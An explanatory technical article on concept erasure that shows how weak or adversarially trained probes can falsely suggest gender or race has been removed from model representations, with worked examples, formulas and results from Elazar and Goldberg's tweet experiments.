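# Underpowered probes and false claims of complete concept erasure

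## What a failed attempt to recover a concept shows

Concept erasure is a group of machine-learning techniques that remove an attribute, such as gender or race, from the vectors of numbers a model computes internally. People use it to keep later decisions from depending on the attribute, or to share the vectors without revealing it. They usually check the result by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the altered vectors. The normal evidence for complete erasure is a probe that does no better than guessing. This is limited evidence, because a badly trained probe can fail even when the attribute is still there.

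For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short professional biographies from a public archive of web pages, covering 28 occupations, and inferred each subject's gender (as one of two values) from the pronouns. They trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from the text, as a recruiting system might. To do this, they first turned each biography into a representation, the vector that a model computes for an input and passes on to later computation. The simplest dense representation averages ready-made vectors for the biography's words. They also tried deleting first names and words such as *she*, *his* and *mr* beforehand. Even then, the classifiers tended to identify a person's occupation more reliably when most people in it shared that person's gender, so the remaining words still carried information about gender.

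The concept to remove here is gender, which is labeled for each example. Erasure means any change to the representation, or to the model that produces it, that aims to make the concept unrecoverable. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) attempted it on the same kind of data in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. They removed a "gender direction" from every word vector and gave words that differ only in gender the same vector. They then trained an occupation model on the altered vectors, froze it, and fitted a logistic classifier (the probe) to predict gender from the model's last internal layer. The probe's accuracy was 86% with the original word vectors and 66% with the altered ones.

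### Chance level

Whether 66% is a good or a bad result depends on the score possible without looking at the representation. Men are the subjects of 53.7% of the biographies (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*), so a classifier that always answers "man" is right 53.7% of the time. This share of the most common class is the chance level. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses the same idea, and counts erasure as successful only if no probe of a given kind can beat a classifier that ignores the representation and knows only the proportions of the labels. Leakage is recovery of the concept above chance level on held-out examples, which are not used to train the probe. The 66% therefore amounts to about 12 points of leakage.

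A probe's accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the larger class, which many people assume is 50% even when the classes are unequal. Among the surgeons in Prost and colleagues' counts, there are 11,637 biographies of one gender and 2,023 of the other. (Their table gives the larger number to women, but it also lists ten times as many male nurses as female ones, so the column headings have evidently been swapped.) Always answering "man" is therefore right for 85% of surgeons. A gender probe with 86% accuracy would be strong evidence of leakage on the whole collection but almost none on the surgeons alone. The baseline also differs between datasets. In a collection of tweets that Akbari and colleagues use, with dialect as the concept, the larger group makes up 63.07%, so a probe accuracy of 63% is no evidence of leakage. On the biographies, the same accuracy would indicate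 more than nine points of leakage.

Published results are seldom exactly at chance, and authors differ in how they describe the gap. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, call a gender accuracy of around 56% on the biographies approximately random chance, though it is about two points above the majority share. On a test set as large as the one De-Arteaga and colleagues set aside (99,335 biographies), the standard error of such an accuracy is about 0.16 points, so a two-point gap would be a small but real leak. Closing the gap can also reduce accuracy on other information. With one erasure method, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, got gender accuracies from 64.1% down to 54.0% depending on the settings, while occupation accuracy fell from 70.2% to 54.2%. Researchers who want to publish a method that erases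 one concept and preserves others therefore have some reason to interpret a near-chance score generously.

### What success and failure prove

Suppose a probe predicts gender correctly for 66% of held-out biographies. If this result is not due to sampling noise and no person appears in both the training and test sets, then a rule that recovers the concept exists, because the probe is one. The test biographies must be held out because a flexible classifier can memorize the labels of its training examples even when the representation contains nothing about the concept.

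If the probe scores 53.7%, the experimenter has learned that one procedure, with its particular classifier, data and settings, did not find a useful rule. Another procedure might. A probe's expected accuracy on new examples is a lower bound on what the best classifier could do, and a failed probe leaves that bound at chance, where it was before any training. The 66% is also only a lower bound. Prost and colleagues used a logistic classifier, which can separate the two groups only with a flat boundary, and a more flexible probe might have scored higher on the same vectors.

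Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the same argument in terms of information. The mutual information between a representation and a label is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. On average, a probe's log loss is never lower than the remaining uncertainty, so subtracting the average loss from the initial uncertainty gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound tightens as the probe's predictions approach the true probabilities, and they conclude that researchers should use the best probe available. They were studying grammar, where other researchers worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes. That worry has little force in erasure, because anyone who obtains the vectors can also train a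 probe to learn the task.

If each probe gives a lower bound, it makes sense to try several and keep the highest score, as Akbari and colleagues do with various nonlinear classifiers. Many erasure methods, however, rely on one probe, the training adversary, which learns to predict the concept while the model learns to make it fail. Edwards and Storkey (2015), who used this approach early on in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, called it "unrealistic" to expect to train the adversary to a global optimum at each step. The adversary's failure at the end of training may therefore reflect its own limits more than what the representation contains. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, cite six earlier papers in which stronger classifiers recovered attributes from such representations, including Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 study of tweets.

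False claims of erasure matter because other people act on them. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells representations to a vendor, who then sells predictions made from them. Some vendors care only about accuracy and will use gender if it helps, while others may want to discriminate. The owner never sees what the vendor trains. If the owner's adversary is too weak, the owner underestimates how unfair a hostile vendor's predictions can be, and the representations have already been sold by the time anyone notices. Balunović and colleagues add that regulators were drafting rules to hold companies accountable for data they cannot guarantee to be non-discriminatory, so a mistaken claim can also cause legal problems for whoever made it. Simai and colleagues warn of a "false sense of protection" when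 erasure is too weak. Users who believe gender has been erased have less reason to check decisions for bias.

### The best possible accuracy

For two equally common groups there is an exact expression for the accuracy that every probe is trying to reach. Any classifier with two answers amounts to a set S of representations for which it answers "woman", with "man" for all the others. Write W(S) for the share of women's biographies whose representations fall in S, and M(S) for the share of men's. The classifier is right about the women inside S and the men outside it:

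accuracy = ½ · W(S) + ½ · (1 − M(S)) = (1 + W(S) − M(S)) / 2

Only the difference W(S) − M(S) depends on the classifier. Its maximum over all possible sets S is the statistical distance D between the two groups' distributions, also called total variation distance. Madras and colleagues define D this way. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + D)/2, which Balunović and colleagues use as an upper bound on the accuracy of any adversary.

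The set S that maximizes W(S) − M(S) contains exactly the places where women's representations are denser than men's. Including such a place adds more to W(S) than to M(S), while including a place where men's are denser shrinks the difference. The optimal classifier therefore picks, for each representation, the group under which that representation is more likely. Balunović and colleagues prove this as a lemma.

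A small case makes it concrete. Let the representation be a single number with four possible levels, and take 100 women and 100 men.

| Level | Women | Men | Better answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | woman | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | man | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | man | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | woman | 40 |

The best classifier is right 160 times out of 200, or 80%. The best set is levels 1 and 4, which hold 80% of the women and 20% of the men, so D is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and (1 + 0.6)/2 is also 80%.

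When the groups are unequal in size, the optimal classifier weights each density by its group's size, and accuracy becomes less sensitive to leakage. Suppose the surgeons' representations followed the table. Levels 1 and 4 are four times as likely for a woman's biography as for a man's, but there are nearly six times as many men, so "man" remains the better guess at every level. The best possible accuracy is then 85%, which is chance level, although D is still 0.6 and the representation carries much information about gender. Even a perfect probe's accuracy would therefore show no leakage. Balancing the groups in the probe's training and test data, or weighting them equally, fixes this, and the best accuracy is again (1 + D)/2.

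A probe's true accuracy also sets a minimum for D. If the majority share is m and the accuracy is a, D must be at least (a − m)/(1 − m), since a probe can beat the majority answer only by correctly classifying members of the minority, who make up 1 − m of the examples. The 66% that Prost and colleagues found implies a D of at least 0.27, and the 56% that Simai and colleagues treat as chance implies at least 0.05. Neither figure gives a maximum for D. Computing D itself requires the density of each group's representations, which nobody knows for the 768-dimensional vectors of a language model such as BERT. Some erasure methods restrict the model so that they can calculate or bound D.

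### Where a probe loses accuracy

A trained probe usually ends up below the best possible accuracy, and the shortfall has three sources. Learning theory has long distinguished the first two, and Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the third. Let A be the best possible accuracy, B the best accuracy within the chosen probe family (linear classifiers, say), C the accuracy on new examples of the family member that fits the training data best, and P the accuracy of the probe that training actually produced. Then

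A − P = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − P)

The first term is approximation error, which occurs when the probe family cannot express the rule. The second is estimation error, which occurs when there are too few data to identify the rule. The third is optimization error, which occurs when training stops before finding the best fit.

All three can occur in the table above. A linear probe on a single number can only make one cut, with "woman" on one side and "man" on the other. Its best cut separates level 1 from the rest and scores 65%, a loss of 15 points that more data will not recover. A probe that can give a separate answer for each level, but has seen only one training example per level, copies that example's label. The label matches the level's more common group four times in five, so the probe's expected accuracy is 68%. With three examples per level and a majority vote, it is about 74%. Even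 with unlimited data, this second probe scores only 65% if training starts with the answer "woman" at every level, corrects one level at a time, and stops after the first correction.

The linear probe and the half-trained one have the same score for unrelated reasons, and an experimenter can't tell from the score which reason applies. If bad training leaves the linear probe's threshold in the middle, between levels 2 and 3, the probe scores exactly 50%. An experimenter who relied on that score alone would report complete erasure, even though gender can be recovered from the representation with 80% accuracy.

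The probe family determines the first of these losses, and enlarging it usually raises the second, because a richer family has more ways to fit the accidents of a particular sample. Sample size mainly affects the second. According to *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), a larger dataset will probably take more computation to reach the same optimization error, so more data under a fixed training budget can increase the third loss. Regularization, typically a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small, acts like a change of family. Too much of it leaves the probe unable to express the rule, and too little lets it fit noise.

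Training length mostly affects the third loss, C − P. This loss can be negative, because a probe that trains for a long time may fit noise in the training data, and stopping early then sometimes improves accuracy on new examples. The search over settings can affect all three losses. If the experimenter tries too few combinations before keeping the one that does best on separate validation data, any of the losses can be larger than necessary. For example, the experimenter may never try a regularization weak enough for the probe to detect the signal.

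Limited computing time forces a trade-off between training a probe on more examples and fitting it more precisely. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) summarizes Bottou and Bousquet's result that, when computation is the limit, a rough fit to all the examples can beat a precise fit to a subsample. Someone with 250,000 training biographies and a small computing budget may be tempted to train the probe to convergence on only 10,000 of them. This produces a tidy training curve, but the probe may be a weaker test of whether the concept can still be recovered.

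## Training a fresh probe after erasure is finished

In adversarial removal, the adversary cannot settle on its best rule because the model keeps changing the representations while the adversary trains. Experimenters see this adversary's accuracy first, and some researchers have published no other figure. A new probe, trained from scratch after the model has stopped changing, can recover a concept that the adversary could apparently no longer detect.

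### How adversarial removal works

Adversarial removal uses three networks. The encoder turns an input, such as a tweet, into a representation. The task classifier uses the representation to predict something useful, such as whether the tweet is positive or negative, and the training adversary uses it to predict the concept. Each training step measures the task classifier's loss and the adversary's loss on a small batch of examples. The task classifier and the adversary then each adjust their weights to lower their own loss, while the encoder adjusts its weights to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's.

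Software for training neural networks normally moves every weight in the direction that lowers a loss, so the encoder's second aim needs a trick. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, supplied one, the gradient-reversal layer. They wanted a network trained on labeled images of one kind, such as synthetic ones, to work on another kind, and they tried to make the two kinds indistinguishable in its representations. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. Representations pass forward through it unchanged. On the way back, the layer multiplies the gradient (the slope of the adversary's loss with respect to each number) by −λ. With μ for the size of a training step, the updates are:

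change in adversary weights = −μ × (slope of adversary loss)

change in encoder weights = −μ × (slope of task loss − λ × slope of adversary loss)

The adversary learns like any other classifier, while the encoder is updated to make the adversary perform worse. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this adversarial update relative to the task. At λ = 0 the adversary has no influence on the encoder, and if λ is too large, the model may not learn its task at all.

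### Why the adversary's score is weak evidence

Ganin and Lempitsky noted that the adversary's loss estimates how different the two groups' representations are, provided that the adversary has been trained to tell them apart optimally. They also noted that the distributions of these representations change constantly during training. An adversary that takes one small step for each change in the encoder is always fitting representations that are about to change again.

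Experimenters also have reasons to keep the adversary from becoming too strong or too weak during training. Edwards and Storkey alternated one update to the adversary with one to the rest of the model. They observed that the encoder gets weak gradients from an adversary that is too competent and uninformative gradients from one that is not competent enough. They sometimes got better results by skipping the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%. This rule makes the adversary's accuracy depend partly on the thresholds, so that accuracy is a poor measure of leakage.

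The encoder can also raise the adversary's loss without removing anything. *SISER* (2026), a study of emotion recognition in speech, points out that gradient reversal makes the encoder do badly on speaker classification without specifying how it should fail. One way to fail is to be confidently wrong, which *ALBAR* (2025) describes in a video classifier trained not to recognize actions from motionless clips. The classifier still picked up the scene, and met its training objective by confidently predicting a wrong class. Similarly, a representation that makes an adversary label every woman a man and every man a woman still contains gender perfectly. For this reason, *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) trains the encoder to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible, instead of making the true label look unlikely.

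### A game that goes in circles

In a toy game with two weights, an adversary can average 50% accuracy while the concept remains in the representation. Let s be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, with the two groups equally common. The representation is a single number, r = a·s, where the encoder's weight a sets how strongly it encodes the concept. The adversary multiplies r by its own weight w and answers "woman" if the result is positive. It is right about everyone when a·w is positive and wrong about everyone when it is negative.

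The adversary changes w to raise a·w, and the encoder changes a to lower it. The slope of a·w is a in the direction of w, and w in the direction of a. With very small steps the two therefore follow

dw/dt = a and da/dt = −w

If they start at a = 1 and w = 0, the solution is a = cos t and w = sin t. The sum a² + w² stays at 1, so the pair moves around a circle and never reaches the point a = w = 0, where both could rest. This is one full turn:

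| Time t | a | w | Adversary's accuracy | Fresh probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% (guessing) | 100% |
| π/4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% | 100% |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 3π/4 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0% | 100% |
| π | −1 | 0 | 50% (guessing) | 100% |
| 5π/4 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 100% | 100% |
| 3π/2 | 0 | −1 | 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 7π/4 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0% | 100% |

The adversary is right for half of the turn and wrong for the other half. If the encoder is frozen at any moment when a is not zero, every woman has the representation a and every man has −a, so a fresh probe needs only one labeled example of each to classify everybody correctly. The concept is absent only at the two instants when a = 0. At t = π/2, one of those instants, the adversary's weight is at its largest, so the encoder's next step carries a past zero and the encoder encodes the concept again with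 the opposite sign. The adversary scores 50% at t = π/2, and also at t = π, when the concept is strongest.

The equations are well known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) poses the same game as an exercise and derives the same circular orbit. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) proves that the circle also appears when a more realistic loss replaces the plain product. If the toy adversary uses the standard log loss, its equations match those in the 2018 paper. The pair then moves more slowly while the adversary is right, so from the same starting point the adversary is right about 58% of the time instead of half.

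Real training takes finite steps. If both weights move at once with step size h, each step multiplies their distance from the center by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% over 100 steps, so at its peaks the encoder represents the concept more strongly than it did at the start. The weights settled into stable cycles when Mescheder and colleagues updated them in turn.

The game is only an illustration, with two weights, no task and no competing features, and nobody has established that circling explains the published failures. Mescheder and colleagues also showed that training converges near the solution if the experimenter adds noise to the inputs or penalizes steep slopes in the classifier. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) likewise finds that a newer kind of GAN circles endlessly only without such a penalty. The fresh probe also scores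 perfectly in the game, far better than probes usually do after adversarial training.

### Elazar and Goldberg's tweets

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) contains the best-known measurement of the gap. Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets. An earlier research group had inferred the race of each author in the first collection from location and wording, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only labels with more than 80% confidence. They used dialect as a stand-in for race, with African-American English for Black authors and Standard American English for white ones. The second collection covered 436 Twitter users, whose age group (18 to 34, or 35 and over) and gender were manually annotated. They trained on 166,000 tweets from the first collection and 160,000 from the second, and held out another 10,000 from each for testing during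 development.

Each model predicted either whether a tweet had originally contained positive or negative emojis (the sentiment task) or whether it had addressed another user (the mention task). Elazar and Goldberg removed the tokens that revealed the answer. They also balanced every dataset so that each task answer and each group made up half of the tweets. Chance level was therefore 50%, and neither race nor gender was a useful shortcut for the task.

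The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, here of 300 numbers. The final summary was the representation. The task classifier and the adversary were both small networks with one hidden layer of 300 units. Training ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, with λ = 1. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder, computed the representations, and trained a fresh probe on them, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same split of the tweets.

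Before any erasure, a network trained directly on the tweets predicted race with 83.9% accuracy, gender with 67.7% and age with 64.8%, which gave a measure of how much there was to remove. Neither of the two tasks required these attributes, but probes recovered all three from the representations of an encoder trained only for one task. When an adversary was added to the training, its accuracy peaked early, then fell and fluctuated around 50% for the rest of training. On the sentiment task with race as the concept, the adversary scored 49.0% after 50 epochs, while a fresh probe trained afterward scored 56.0% on the same tweets.

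| Task | Concept | Task accuracy, without and with adversary | Fresh probe, no adversary | Fresh probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4%, 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 81.2%, 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5%, 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 74.7%, 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is half a point. The adversary's 49.0% is two standard errors below chance, which could be luck, but the probe's 56.0% is twelve above. The leakage is modest, but adversarial training removed much less than we would conclude from the adversary's score. For sentiment, it removed about 60% of the leakage above chance, but for gender it removed only about a sixth, from 10.1 points to 8.5.

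The study's table of results also gives the difference between the fresh probe and the adversary for each row. In the first row, this difference is 5.0 points, although the probe's accuracy of 56.0% is 7.0 points above the adversary's 49.0%. The table appears to compare distances from 50%, which are 6.0 points for the probe and 1.0 for the adversary. Quoting the 5.0 as the gap in accuracy therefore understates it.

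When Elazar and Goldberg then used another 166,000 tweets that had played no part in adversarial training, the probe's accuracy on race rose to 59.7%. The encoder had learned to hide race in particular tweets, so it plausibly hid race less well in others. For gender and age, however, later tests on new samples weakened the evidence. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues found in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited* that probes of the mention-task encoders generalize poorly.

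### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by widening its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, while keeping the fresh probe at 300. On the sentiment task, no wider adversary beat the original, and the probe's accuracy ranged from 56.2% to 58.1%. For gender, the widest adversary worked best, lowering the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, a width of 500 worked best, with a probe accuracy of 54.3%, but at 5,000 the probe reached 60.2%, slightly above its accuracy with no adversary.

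They also varied λ between 0.5 and 5. On the sentiment task, every other value left more leakage than the default, and at λ = 5 the model never learned the task and its accuracy stayed at 50.0%. For age, λ = 5 reduced the probe's accuracy to 53.2%, but accuracy on the mention task fell to 69.0%, from 74.7% without an adversary.

Their third approach was to train several adversaries at once, each with different starting weights, hoping each would detect a different trace of the concept. Two adversaries did worse than one on the sentiment task (57.4%), and five did better (54.8%). With five, the model's accuracy on the task stayed at chance for the first five epochs, and with ten it could not learn the task at all. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) gives a likely reason for the modest gains. Adversaries that differ only in their starting weights tend to learn similar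 things, so the group behaves like a single adversary unless the training objective pushes them apart.

Elazar and Goldberg also tried restarting the adversary from new weights every few epochs, training it for a while before it influenced the encoder, adding hidden layers, and adding random dropout. None of these changes improved on the first three methods, and neither did combinations of those methods. Results were worse on a harder version of the sentiment data, in which 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class came from one racial group and 80% of those in the other class came from the other group. Probe accuracy was 60.6% with the standard adversary, between 63.8% and 69.4% with wider adversaries, and 58.6% with five adversaries together.

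Tuning these settings by the adversary's own accuracy can favor the encoder that leaks more. For gender, the standard adversary ended about half a point from chance, judging by the differences in the same table, and the fresh probe recovered 8.5 points. The adversary with 5,000 units ended about 4 points from chance, but the fresh probe recovered only 5.6 points.

*Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training* (2018) compared two ways of updating an image encoder. During training, both kept the adversary close to chance, and the standard update did so slightly better. When the experimenters then fixed the encoders and trained new classifiers exhaustively, the other update had the lasting effect.

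### What the encoder left behind

The gap may arise because the encoder and the adversary overfit together. In their conference talk, Elazar and Goldberg described this as memorizing the training data, so that all the sensitive information is removed from the training tweets but still leaks from new ones at test time.

If the leak came from the adversary overfitting its training tweets, those tweets' representations would contain no trace of race, and a probe trained on some of them would score 50% on the rest. Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh probes on 90% of the training set and tested them on the remaining 10%. The probes scored 62.2% for race on the sentiment task, 64.3% for race on the mention task, 58.1% for gender and 59.7% for age. The adversary's training tweets still had these concepts in their representations, so overfitting cannot explain the leak.

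"Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data" looked for the source of the leak by combining parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary (unprotected) and one trained against five (protected). Each encoder consists of word vectors and an LSTM that reads them. A probe recovered race with 67.8% accuracy when the unprotected LSTM read the protected word vectors, and with 59.3% accuracy when the protected LSTM read the unprotected ones. Most of the leakage therefore came from the way the LSTM combined words.

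They proposed that rare words caused the part that came from the word vectors. They repeated the adversarial training ten times and collected the tweets that at least nine of the ten probes labeled the same way. The words in those tweets were less frequent in the training data than the words in tweets on which the probes disagreed, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. A rare word's vector gets few updates during training, so a rare word that one group uses may remain a clue. This mechanism is different from circling, and both could operate in the same model.

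### Studies that stopped at the adversary

Before this study, researchers sometimes treated the adversary's accuracy as the measure of erasure. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trained a model to predict the star ratings of online reviews while hiding the reviewer's gender, age and country. The country adversary's accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 53.4% for an otherwise identical model without adversarial training and 20.0% for always guessing one country. The gender adversary's accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 62.3% for always guessing the majority gender. Li and colleagues concluded that the representations hid much of the personal information. That may be true, but Elazar and Goldberg objected that Li and colleagues had trained no other classifier to verify it.

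In *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018) used one classifier as the adversary while training a model on reviews. After the model was finished, they trained a second classifier, with the same design but separate weights, to measure privacy.

The gap persists in newer models. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026) studies systems that predict short listener responses such as "mm-hm", and uses an adversary to hide which of 146 listeners is speaking. It warns that under gradient reversal the adversary's accuracy can fall toward chance while the listener's identity is still recoverable. A fresh probe with the adversary's architecture identified the listener 69.9% of the time without adversarial training and 55.1% of the time after training with the strongest adversary, compared with 0.69% by chance.

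### How to run the check

The experimenter first freezes the encoder's weights and computes the representations once for every example. The encoder must be the version that people will use. In the toy game, an encoder saved at t = π/2 is clean and one saved slightly later is not, so a result for one saved version does not carry over to another. Any further training of the encoder requires a new probe.

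The next step is to discard the adversary and train a new probe on the frozen encoder, because the encoder was trained against the adversary's current weights. Suppose the toy encoder stops at t = 3π/4, with a = −0.71 and w = 0.71. If the adversary continues to train, its weight falls at a rate of 0.71, so it takes one unit of time to reach zero, and the adversary misclassifies everybody until then. A probe that starts at w = 0 classifies everybody correctly after its first step.

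The fresh probe then trains from new random weights until it stops improving. Using the same architecture as the probe used during erasure is a good first test, because a higher score cannot be due to a more powerful classifier. Other kinds of probe should follow. The examples should preferably be ones the encoder never trained on. Training the probe takes little compute compared with training the model, since the representations need to be computed only once.

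A score well below chance also counts as leakage. If a two-way probe is right 43% of the time on balanced groups, reversing its answers makes it right 57% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg had two fresh probes score below 50%, at 42.8% for gender with λ = 2 and 43.7% for age with λ = 3, and treated these scores as just as informative as scores equally far above 50%. On 10,000 tweets, such scores are more than twelve standard errors from chance. The experimenter should use one half of the held-out examples to decide whether to reverse the answers and the other half to measure accuracy, because choosing the better direction after seeing the final score makes noise look like leakage.

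When two groups are unequal in size, a probe's accuracy has to be further below 50% to show leakage. In the biographies, 53.7% of the subjects are men, so a probe that always answers "woman" is right 46.3% of the time and has learned nothing. Reversing a probe's answers beats always answering "man" only if the probe's accuracy was below 46.3%. By this measure, a probe at 40% shows 6.3 points of leakage and one at 47% shows none. With many classes, reversal is almost useless. If a probe were wrong about every one of the 146 listeners, each answer would rule out one name, and a guess among the other 145 would be right 0.690% of the time instead of 0.685%. In that case, the probe's log loss or its full table of predicted and true labels is a better place to look for a systematic error.

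## Giving the probe enough examples

A fresh probe can fail because it trains on too few examples, and this is especially likely with erased representations. Erasure probably removes the large differences between the groups first, since those are the easiest to find, and may leave only a slight difference in each of several hundred dimensions. To exploit such a leak, a probe must estimate all of these differences, and with little data its estimates are mostly error.

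### A weak signal in many dimensions

Suppose women's and men's representations each have d numbers, and each number varies independently around its group's center with a normal distribution of variance 1. Measured from the midpoint between the two centers, the women's center is at +m and the men's is at −m, where m is a vector of length s.

The ideal classifier measures how far a representation lies in the direction of m and predicts "woman" if the result is positive. It is right with probability Φ(s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. At s = 0.25 its accuracy is 59.9%, close to the 59.7% that Elazar and Goldberg's probe reached on unseen tweets.

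A probe has to estimate m from data. The simplest way is to subtract the men's average representation from the women's and halve the result. With n training examples, half from each group, this gives w = m + e, where e is an error with variance 1/n in each dimension. The probe answers "woman" when the product w·x is positive. For a woman's representation x, this product has mean w·m and a standard deviation equal to the length of w, so the probe's accuracy is

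Φ(w·m / length of w)

The error e points in a random direction, which in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to m, so w·m is close to m·m = s². The squared length of w is about s² plus the squared length of e, and each of the d entries of e adds about 1/n. Therefore

accuracy ≈ Φ( s² / √(s² + d/n) )

The probe must also estimate the midpoint, but only the error along w matters there, and it costs almost nothing. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, give an equivalent formula for Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic linear classifier, and credit earlier work that proved it exact as n and d grow together. (Their n counts the examples per group, and their signal is the distance between the centers, 2s.)

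For s = 0.25 and d = 768, the size of BERT's vectors, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Signal, s² | Noise, d/n | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0625 | 0.768 | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 0.077 | 56.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.0625 | 0.008 | 59.3% |
| Unlimited | 0.0625 | 0 | 59.9% |

With 1,000 examples, the noise is twelve times the signal and the probe finds 2.7 of the 9.9 points of leakage. It finds about half of them at n = d/(3s²), which is 4,096 examples here. Halving s quadruples the number of examples needed to find the same fraction of the leakage. For a much stronger leak, with s = 2, a probe with 100 examples reaches about 88% accuracy, and the best possible is 97.7%.

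If the signal is spread evenly, a classifier that uses only one of the 768 numbers is right 50.4% of the time. If the whole signal were in one number and the experimenter knew which, 1,000 examples would give 59.8% accuracy. Knowing which numbers carry the signal can replace a great deal of data. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, simulated two groups that differed in about 90 of 4,500 features, and trained a similar classifier on 30 examples of each. It misclassified 25.2% of new examples when it used every feature, but only 1.3% when it used just the few features that best separated the training examples. With weaker signals or more features, the error from using every feature approached 50%. Selecting features doesn't help when every feature carries an equal, tiny share of the signal.

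The formula is optimistic in assuming that the numbers vary independently and equally. A probe that must also learn how 768 numbers vary together needs more data. High accuracy on the training examples doesn't show that the probe has enough of them. A linear probe with 768 weights and a threshold can normally separate any 769 representations, whatever their labels, so it can score 100% on 700 training examples even if the labels are random.

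### Training examples and test examples

The experimenter needs enough training examples to make the probe accurate and enough test examples to measure its accuracy precisely. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is 50/√N percentage points for N test examples, or 1.6 points for 1,000. The probe in the first row of the table has a true accuracy of 52.7%, which is 1.7 standard errors above chance with 1,000 test examples. Experimenters commonly require a measured accuracy about two standard errors above chance, and this probe would fall short about 60% of the time. The experimenter would then report chance-level accuracy for a representation from which an ideal classifier recovers gender 59.9% of the time.

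The true leakage has to be about 2.8 standard errors for the measured score to pass the two-standard-error mark four times in five. This requires about (1.4/L)² test examples, where L is the leakage, the probe's true accuracy minus chance, as a fraction. The probe at 52.7% needs about 2,600 examples, and the probe at 56.7% needs 440. A probe one percentage point above chance needs nearly 20,000.

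More test examples make the measurement more precise but don't improve the probe. On the 99,335 biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues set aside for testing, an accuracy of 52.7% on balanced groups would be about 17 standard errors above chance. That would prove a leak, but the experimenter would still underestimate its size by more than seven percentage points.

When labeled examples are scarce, using most of them for training, as is usually done, can hide a leak. If 2,000 examples are split into 1,800 for training and 200 for testing, the probe's true accuracy rises to 53.6%, but this is only one standard error above chance. With an even split, it is 1.7 standard errors above chance. For weak leaks, the probe's accuracy above chance grows roughly with the square root of the training size, and the precision of the test grows with the square root of the test size, so an even split is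 close to the best.

If one group is much smaller than the other, the experimenter shouldn't throw away the surplus. In the Gaussian model, n₁ examples of one group and n₂ of the other are equivalent to 4n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) examples split equally between the groups. The 13,660 surgeons' biographies, 2,023 of them about women, are therefore equivalent to about 6,900 balanced examples, while cutting the men down to 2,023 would leave 4,046. Keeping the surplus can at most double the effective number of examples compared with cutting the groups to equal size. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found a similar pattern in unerased language models. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, and measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). With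 1 to 10 positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was under 0.01.

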